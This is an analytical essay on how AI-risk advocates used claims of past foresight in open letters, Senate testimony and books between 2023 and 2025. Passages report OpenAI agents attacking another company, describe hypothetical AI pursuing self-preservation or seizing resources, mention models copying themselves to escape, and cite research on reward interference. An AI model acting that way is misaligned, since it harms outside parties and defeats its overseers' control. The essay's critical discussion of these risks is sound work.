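# The claim that experts warned about AI for decades: its use in testimony, open letters and books, 2023–2025

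## What the claim says and which warnings it points to

Between 2023 and 2025, many people who wanted governments to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) supported their case by arguing that they or earlier thinkers had seen the danger coming and that nobody had listened. They made this argument in testimony to the US Senate, in open letters and in books. It is a foresight claim, an argument that someone deserves belief now because they, or people they agree with, saw the matter coming.

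Two groups make foresight claims about AI. AI risk advocates mainly press for action against loss of control over advanced AI, or against extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all humans. AI ethics researchers mainly study the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and misinformation. The two research communities seldom mix. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by topic and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. The groups also differ over the term "alignment", which usually means the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Ethics researchers tend to ask whose goals those are.

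The advocates' warnings have since reached a wider public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly treat them as a safety alarm, much as passengers would treat a warning from Boeing's head of safety before takeoff.

### The argument in steps

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, gives the general form of the argument in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. With R. P. Eddy he wrote the 2017 book *Warnings*, about experts who foresaw disasters and could not get a hearing. They call such people Cassandras, after the figure in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. One of their cases is Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded, before Hurricane Katrina, that the levees would not hold. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

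1. Someone with relevant knowledge warned of an event.
2. The people who could have acted ignored the warning.
3. Events bore the warning out.
4. So a present warning, from the same person or from people of the same view, deserves belief.
5. So governments should act on it.

Clarke also relies on a template he built with Eddy, the "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the person warning, the nature of the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. They meant it to separate real Cassandras from scaremongers, and then applied it to current worries, including AI.

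In a 2017 commentary for the technology news site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known AI risk advocate, was a modern Cassandra. They compared him with the engineers who warned about the O-ring seals on the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986. But the event Yudkowsky warns of, human extinction, has not happened, so anyone who says that events have borne out the warnings about AI must mean some other event.

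Most versions of the argument are shorter and leave out that event. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist article, contrasts Alan Turing's warning that machines would take control with the many researchers today who play the concern down. Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, had warned for years but development had raced on. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists reasons people ignored the mathematician Norbert Wiener, including that the AI of his day was primitive. That reason deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it is hard to say what a government in 1960 should have done about machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

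A related move is to quote an admission, a statement of risk by someone with an interest in denying it, such as the head of an AI company. An admission can be persuasive because it goes against the speaker's interest, even if the speaker foresaw nothing.

### The warnings and the events

The same few names and dates recur throughout the debate.

- 1951: Turing, the British mathematician, lectures in Manchester on *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* and raises the prospect of machines taking control.
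- 1960: Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, warns in the journal *Science* about machines whose purposes differ from those of their makers.
- 1965: I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing, publishes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".
- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation concerned with AI that surpasses people.
- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. The title word means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
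- November 2022: The company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, on the 30th by the date in HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Behind it is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. OpenAI (2022) called the release a research preview.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.

The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted people to return to the older texts. What the releases confirmed depends on what those texts contained.

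### Four things "they were right" can mean

A person who was "right about AI" may have correctly predicted that AI would become powerful, when it would, by what technical route (for instance, neural networks trained on text rather than rules written by hand), or that it would cause a given harm. Being right about one of these does not establish that the person was right about another.

One of Clarke's own cases shows why. In 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told Congress that human activity was changing the climate, and the climate then changed as he had predicted. Some three decades later he predicted that seas would rise much faster and further than the UN's climate panel expected, by perhaps 5 to 9 metres in as little as 50 years. His earlier success is some reason to listen, since it suggests that he understands the climate and does not raise alarms idly. But in 1988 he was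 addressing whether the planet was warming and why, and the newer prediction depends on how quickly ice melts. As evidence for it, Clarke cites a warm period more than 115,000 years ago, when the planet was about one degree warmer than today and the seas were that much higher. This shows how high the water can get, but not that it would get there in 50 years, so even someone who fully accepts the 1988 testimony still needs separate evidence on the speed.

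The same holds for AI. The release of ChatGPT supported the prediction that machines would one day converse fluently. It provided very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because there was no superintelligence to observe. A feeble AI cannot wipe out humanity, so each gain in capability does remove one reason for dismissing the danger. Other reasons for doubt may remain, and having expected capable machines does not answer them.

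How much credit a person can earn also depends on whether they gave a warning or a forecast. A warning is a statement that something bad could happen, with or without a date or a probability. A forecast can be checked because it specifies what will happen and by when, or how likely it is. Yudkowsky gave a warning when he told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew which. He left the date open because, he argued, by the time anyone knows it, it will be too late to prepare. That argument may well be sound, but an arrival after five years would fit what he said about timing as well as an arrival after sixty, so neither would do much to support it.

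Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, meaning what is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The predictions varied widely, and the most common placed AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper is better known for finding that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts later cleaned up the collection for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which left 65 predictions with a median date of 2030, so about half of the predicted dates have not yet come.

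### Hindsight bias

People judge whether events bore out a warning when they already know what happened. This makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, introduced the experiments that made this bias measurable. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff recalls that his work on the subject was strongly influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which described how signs of the coming attack were missed among irrelevant information.

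In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage came with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had really happened, so three of those groups were told a false outcome. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage.

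English-speaking students who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Fischhoff ran the design six times with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who were told that an outcome had happened rated it as more probable than people who were not. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was greatest for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

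The students also rated each detail's relevance from one to seven. One detail was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who had heard no outcome rated it 4.28 on average, and those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78. This result probably applies most directly to old quotations. A reader who knows how things turned out finds different lines of the same text important, and a remark that listeners in 1951 could have taken as an aside may now look like the lecture's main point.

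People could not correct for the effect when Fischhoff asked them to. In a second experiment, he told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess the answers of other students who did not, and the gap was 8.7 points.

Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how probable various results of the visits were. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given. So someone who says "I saw this coming" may be sincere but mistaken, and a dated text is much better evidence than a recollection.

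Later research supports hindsight bias in general, but its size is less certain than the 1975 figures suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a modest but clear average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, of which one succeeded, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failed. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12.

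It is also unclear how far people can undo the bias. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. Yet in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, an experiment with a gap close to Fischhoff's (60.7% against 49.5%), participants who had already judged with hindsight lowered their estimates when the researchers asked for foresight judgments.

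The bias also affects how harshly people judge those who did not listen, making it easier to conclude that they were warned and did nothing. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski based on a real lawsuit over a flood. Among participants told only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought precautions unnecessary. Among those also told that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, and the figure was 56% when participants were explicitly instructed to avoid hindsight.

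### Why quotations chosen afterwards cannot give a success rate

Yudkowsky drew a further lesson in that chapter from the Challenger disaster, eleven years before Clarke and Eddy used the same disaster to ask whether he was a Cassandra. He wrote that preventing the explosion would have required engineers to attend to every warning sign that looked as severe as the O-ring problem, without knowing which one mattered, though after the accident people remember only one of those signs.

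If someone quotes ten old warnings that came true, the quotations don't show whether people made twenty comparable warnings, half of which came true, or a thousand, of which one in a hundred did. Ralph Gonzalez made this point in a comment on Clarke's essay, saying that he could start a blog for every major city predicting a severe downturn, be right in a few of them, and deserve no credit. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) of *Warnings* grants that Clarke and Eddy chose their cases with above-average skill but doubts that they ever explained how.

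Regulators have had the same difficulty. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies on health and environmental hazards, and in every case there was an early warning but nobody took preventive action. The sequel, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), acknowledged that the lack of false alarms was a gap. To fill it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they judged only four to be false alarms, including the 1976 US swine flu campaign and the sweetener saccharin. About a third were real risks, and another third were still unresolved.

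The finding of four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't show how often warnings come true, because the list consisted of cases that somebody had already disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that the criteria in an earlier publication of the same analysis could label even nonexistent risks as real. The definition of a false alarm is a bigger problem. A case counted only if a regulator had acted on it, which excluded the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. A tally of how often warnings come true would have to include such cases.

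The same selection can support the opposite conclusion. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past panics about new technology, presents Wiener as the original AI alarmist in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Listing his words with scares that came to nothing can make them look like a routine reaction to new machines, while listing them with Challenger and Katrina can make them look like ignored prophecy. Neither collection shows what share of such warnings came true. To find out, someone would have to list the warnings from a given period by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, then count how many were true, false or undecided. Armstrong and Sotala's collection partly does this for predictions of when AI would arrive, but it covers only timelines, so it cannot show how often people who predicted harm from AI were right.

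## The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, which tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter proposed that the pause be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check them. Other AI research could continue. The Institute gave no figure for "more powerful than GPT-4", but in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) its staff suggested a threshold based on compute, the amount of computation used to train a system.

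### Who signed, and what a signature meant

Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in Fortune on 29 March. The Institute counted 27,565 by 5 May, and the web copy of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* later showed 31,810. The signatories included Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Yudkowsky did not sign, and argued in TIME that a six-month pause was far too short. The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, and most signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign. People maliciously added some false names early on.

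Many of the real signatories had reservations. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The responses show that someone could sign the letter only because they wanted AI development to slow down, but the sample is too small and self-selected to show what share of all signatories had such reservations.

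### The research in the first note

In its opening sentence the Institute claims that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research and acknowledged by top AI labs". Its first note cites twelve works for the research. By date of publication, they are:

- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the Institute cites with the date 2016.
- 2017: *Life 3.0*, by Max Tegmark, the Institute's president.
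- 2019: Russell's *Human Compatible*.
- 2020: Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*.
- 2021: "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which comes first in the note, and a paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on harms from language models.
- 2022: papers by Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, Michael Cohen and colleagues on AI that interferes with its own reward, Richard Ngo on alignment, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika on analysing existential risk in AI research, and Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on current AI as a factor in such risk.
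- 2023: a paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues on language models and jobs.

The oldest work on the list is Bostrom's book, and eight of the twelve appeared in 2021 or later. The letter does not mention Turing, Wiener or Good. The Institute appealed to what researchers thought at the time, rather than to the foresight of someone writing in 1951. This avoids the problem of picking old quotations after the event, since a reader could open Carlsmith's paper and judge its argument directly. But "shown" is a strong word for works about losing control of systems that did not yet exist, because they gave reasons to expect a danger and had not observed one. The list is also less independent than it looks, because it includes work by Tegmark, who heads the Institute, and Russell, who advised on the letter.

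Some of the researchers cited in the letter objected. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that the proper concern was what AI companies were already doing, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Dori-Hacohen said that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change. Tegmark answered that citing people only meant claiming that they endorsed the sentence with the citation. Dori-Hacohen's work fits only loosely even by this standard, because the sentence is about human-competitive AI and Dori-Hacohen's point was that the danger doesn't depend on it. If Dori-Hacohen is right, a halt to training above GPT-4 would not stop the systems behind that concern.

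### The Asilomar principles

The oldest statement that the Institute quotes in the body of the letter dates from 2017 and came from a process that the Institute had organised. The Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how staff gathered views from existing reports on AI, reduced them to a draft list of principles and surveyed participants before a conference at Asilomar in California. Small groups reworked the list at the conference, and the Institute then polled everyone on each version of each principle. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles in the final list.

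The letter quotes the twentieth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which holds that advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should manage it with matching care and resources. The Institute then complains that nobody is planning on that scale. The principle is barely a warning, since a profound change may be good or bad, and it isn't a forecast, since it gives no date or probability. Perhaps the Institute chose it because hardly anyone could disagree with it. Two other principles would have served the letter better. The twenty-first names catastrophic and existential risks, and under the fifth, developers should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety.

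The letter called the Asilomar AI Principles "widely-endorsed". They have 5,720 signatures, and an apparently older breakdown on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people. California legislators also introduced a resolution, available on LegiScan, that recites the principles. The phrase is fair enough, but the 90% figure describes guests at a type of conference that the Institute calls invite-only, the later signers selected themselves, and nobody polled the field.

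Endorsing the principles also committed people to very little, and none of the 23 mentions a pause. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that researchers should not assume upper limits on AI, but worried that this principle would distract from nearer problems such as job loss and implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon.

### What the labs had acknowledged

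To show that "top AI labs" had acknowledged the risks, the Institute cited admissions from two interviews with chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The note citing the interviews is missing from some stored copies of the letter, where the note numbering jumps from one to three, but the PDF of 5 May 2023 includes it.

In an ABC News interview that March, covered in Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), Altman said people should be happy that OpenAI is "a little bit scared", and named disinformation, cyberattacks and rapid job losses as worries. He did not share the fear of AI that makes its own decisions and plots to take over, and called the current model a tool "very much in human control". The letter has four rhetorical questions, on propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace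 people, and loss of control of civilisation. Altman shared the first two concerns but took the opposite view on loss of control, at least about the systems of the day.

Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things" in an interview that Time published in January 2023 and presented in the context of the excitement over ChatGPT. The interviewer, Perrigo (2025), later dated the interview to November 2022 in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. The advice therefore counts as a warning given a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, though it specifies no harm.

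In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI pledged to act as if the risks of AGI were existential and wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do the world grievous harm. In the letter, the Institute instead quoted a weaker admission from the same document.

### "That point is now"

OpenAI had written that "at some point, it may be important" to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast compute for new models grows. The Institute quoted the sentence in full and added, "We agree. That point is now."

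The quotation is accurate, and the Institute's reading has support elsewhere in the document, where OpenAI said that developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical junctures. But in the quoted passage OpenAI said "may", and it gave no test for recognising when the point had arrived. It also described a limit on growth, which is much weaker than a halt. A lab that had been quadrupling its compute every year could meet such a limit by agreeing only to double it, but would still break the Institute's pause as soon as it trained a model stronger than GPT-4.

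The quotation shows that OpenAI accepted some limit in principle, but not that the time for one was "now". To support that claim, the Institute pointed to the race between labs and to the growing abilities of current systems, citing two papers on GPT-4. Someone could accept all of this and still think the right time was a model or two away.

OpenAI's wording was also weak because it let the company decide at what point to act on its promise. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. In September 2026, three and a half years after the letter, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still placed that point slightly in the future, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed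 "for much longer". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, and that OpenAI had paused some training after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face.

### Precedents for a pause

In the letter, the Institute also argued from history that society can pause AI because it has "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies. The last note lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples, without details or sources. Some of these examples support the claim much better than others.

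After Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have produced a human clone. This shows that restraint can last for decades, although few people wanted human clones and no large company depended on them. Restraint was less complete with germline modification, which changes genes in a way that children inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed in people yet. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. Nearly everyone else had held back, but one researcher was enough to break the pause. The same weakness in an AI pause would be serious if, as many AI risk advocates believe, a single AI system could be catastrophic.

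The closest match is the pause on gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous or easier to spread. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and in 2017 it lifted the halt after writing rules for reviewing them. Much like the pause the Institute wanted for AI, this temporarily stopped a narrow class of work while officials drew up rules. But it lasted three years, and the government enforced it by withholding federal funding, which the leading AI companies did not depend on.

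Eugenics hardly belongs on the list. It was a movement and a set of state policies under which governments forcibly sterilised people for decades. Nobody suspended it to wait for better safety rules. Many governments abandoned it only after it had done enormous harm, which suggests, if anything, that societies may act much too late.

In its FAQs, the Institute offered a better precedent, the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Biologists had voluntarily halted some experiments, and at the conference they agreed on rules that let most of the work resume. GeekWire noted that the conference was held in the same place as the 2017 AI conference. However, the biologists were pausing their own research, and their field then had hardly any commercial products. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that an AI pause was unlikely, partly because the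 companies did not trust one another to keep to it.

### What became of the pause

At an MIT event in April, Altman replied that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*, 2023). So OpenAI may have been meeting the letter's central demand for a while by following its own schedule.

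The labs never agreed to a pause. In September the Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* acknowledged this and added that competition had, if anything, intensified. Some of the letter's best-known backers had not expected a pause. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown. Musk said in June that he had wanted to put his view on record and had not thought anyone would agree (Fortune, 2023). He had incorporated a company named X.AI on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter's date, according to business records quoted in the discussion under Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*.

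Russell and Tegmark had helped produce the pause letter, which did not mention Turing. As the six months were running out, both men cited him to explain why people should have listened. In the Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Russell wrote that Turing had warned in 1951 of the end of human control and that both the field and governments had ignored him. Tegmark also brought up Turing in the Semafor interview.

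The Institute's account of its letter also changed. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre 2024), written a year later by the Institute's executive director, lists the risks behind the letter. The list includes terrorists' use of AI to build biological and chemical weapons, which the letter never mentions, but not loss of control of civilisation, which the letter does mention. Aguirre also wrote that company leaders had "subsequently" acknowledged the risks, in interviews, joint statements and Senate hearings. The Institute had already cited such acknowledgements in March 2023. Leaders did make more of them later, but Aguirre's order of events makes the letter look more like an early warning than it was.

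## Lab leaders' own warnings quoted back to them, 2023–2024

The Future of Life Institute's open letter based its demand for a pause partly on a sentence that OpenAI had published a month earlier. On 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the date on the letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman a sentence from 2015 and asked about it at a public hearing. Blumenthal chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which heard sworn testimony that day from Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who has long criticised the dominant approach to AI.

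### The question about jobs

In his opening statement, Blumenthal called the displacement of millions of workers "perhaps the biggest nightmare". The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that in the first round of questions he reminded Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asked him what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared that concern.

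Altman answered that he expected a significant impact on jobs, but that it was hard to predict. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. He did not correct Blumenthal's reading of the sentence or name a nightmare. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs* remarked that he didn't really want to answer as he had before.

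After Montgomery and Marcus had both discussed jobs, Marcus added, "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment." He pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was, and said they should find out. Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He said this fear was why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI.

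The senators heard the sentence, but nobody explained it to them. Blumenthal's reading of it as a warning about unemployment is puzzling, because "the continued existence of humanity" is an odd way to describe job losses, and because he mentioned later in the hearing that he and Altman had talked privately. Perhaps he was offering Altman a gentler version for a public session. Or he may have assumed that Altman's worst fear about AI was the same as his own.

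Senator John Kennedy came closer to the subject when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use AI to kill everyone, and to say what rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Hardly anyone would propose that last test without taking loss of control seriously. But Altman was answering Kennedy's hypothetical, and he never told the senators that he believed its premise.

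### The 2015 post

The sentence Blumenthal read comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which Altman posted on his blog early in 2015. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. The post's next sentence shows that by "greatest" he meant the threat with the worst possible outcome. Some other threats, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high mortality rate, seemed to him more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. He did not estimate the probability of extinction.

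Altman wrote nothing about jobs, but he did explain how a machine might wipe people out, in terms close to those of Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* he recommended as the best thing he had seen on the topic. A machine pursuing some other goal might do so without hating people, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. Altman compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without bearing them ill will. He gave two reasons why programmers might fail to prevent such an outcome: programs often achieve their goals in ways that nobody predicted, and survival is useful for so many goals that a machine might pursue it without being asked to.

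Altman was as uncertain about timing as Yudkowsky, and found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. His post is therefore a warning rather than a forecast. He also suggested that creativity and human intelligence might emerge from a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power, which looks like a good guess after GPT-4. That passage, rather than the line about extinction, is the post's best evidence of foresight, although Altman also allowed that researchers could be "completely off track".

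His remedies came in a second post, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered on 6 March. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, thought superhuman machines were probably still decades away but called on the US government, and all others, to regulate their development. He proposed:

- a new agency, to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do
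- safeguards beyond a certain stage of development, such as computers cut off from any network, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and code reviews by outsiders
- operating rules for the first superhuman system, including a ban on harming humanity, which he admitted nobody knew how to implement
- generous research funding for groups that complied, especially those working on safety

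He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival lab Anthropic.

Altman still wanted much of this in 2023, including an agency, reports on capabilities and outside checks, but he justified it differently. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his written statement for the hearing, asked for licensing or registration of models above a threshold of capability and did not mention extinction. His strongest warning was about capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". He also promised growing caution with more capable models, citing *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In that document, published less than three months earlier, OpenAI had pledged to act as if the risks of AGI were existential.

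Altman had not changed his mind. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) reported about a week after the hearing that he and two colleagues had published a post on how to govern superintelligence. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reported that he joined a public warning about the risk of extinction on 30 May. He seems to have left extinction out of his testimony because of the occasion. Near the end of the hearing, he said it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but that they should also discuss how to confront the risks of more capable systems. That position is reasonable, but it did not answer the question Blumenthal had put to him.

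### Other founders' early statements

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the online forum LessWrong in a 2011 interview that "human extinction will probably occur" eventually, that technology would likely play a part, and that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century". NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quoted the interview the week after Google bought DeepMind for about US$500 million, and called Legg's statement an ominous prediction. Business Insider quoted the same words from Legg, according to *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider*, a post on the forum. Nobody could ever show the part about extinction to be false, because "eventually" sets no time limit and "technology" covers a great deal.

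In 2011, Legg gave a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. TIME recalled the forecast in a profile that described many other people as coming to share his thinking. It is not yet 2028, and a 50% estimate is compatible with either result. But if such a machine appears by then, Legg's forecast will have been much better than those of people who thought the chance negligible.

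In 2014 Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In early 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the company's founding mission. *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over contract breach*, a reformatted news story from NBC News Clone, mentioned the remark in its coverage of the suit. In a complaint reprinted by HackerNoon as *Musk: OpenAI Betrayed the Promise of Safe AI*, Musk's lawyers also stated that he had repeatedly warned of the threat. In court, the warnings help to show why he gave money to OpenAI and what he expected in return. They can serve that purpose even if he was wrong, as long as he was sincere.

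Marcus had used OpenAI's founding documents similarly at the 2023 hearing, to hold the company to a promise rather than to credit it with foresight. He quoted the original mission statement, in which the founders promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said that seven years later the company was largely beholden to Microsoft.

Some people who shared the founders' fear of AI rejected their plan from the start. Musk had told an interviewer that he and Altman wanted AI to be widespread. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay published on the blog Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, compared this to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb.

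Another of Altman's remarks has lasted almost as well as the one Blumenthal read. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reported Altman telling a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". About a decade later, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* observed that the part of the joke about companies had come true, citing the soaring value of Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

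### Why an admission is a different argument

When the head of an AI company calls AI dangerous, listeners infer that he means it because saying so appears to go against his interests. Unlike a claim of foresight, this inference doesn't depend on later events, so a statement from last week works as well as one from 2011. Hindsight bias is therefore much less of a problem, though someone with an agenda can still pick the most frightening line from a hundred interviews.

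An admission is evidence of what the speaker believes, but the belief may be mistaken. It carries most weight when the speaker has seen something outsiders have not. Altman knew far more than the senators about how GPT-4 had behaved in testing. He had no such advantage on superintelligence, because OpenAI had not built it, and anyone could find his reasons in his blog or Bostrom's book.

By this standard, the 2015 sentence was not an admission when Altman wrote it, because he did not yet run an AI company. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong post that reprinted both texts, pointed out that they predate OpenAI. Altman would have made an admission if he had told the Senate, as chief executive, that he still believed the sentence. He conceded only that things could go "quite wrong". Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence had stronger material in 2025 and 2026,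 when they could quote statements that people had made while running labs.

### The Right to Warn letter

Current and former lab employees made the most careful use of the companies' admissions. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024, described risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, endorsed the letter.

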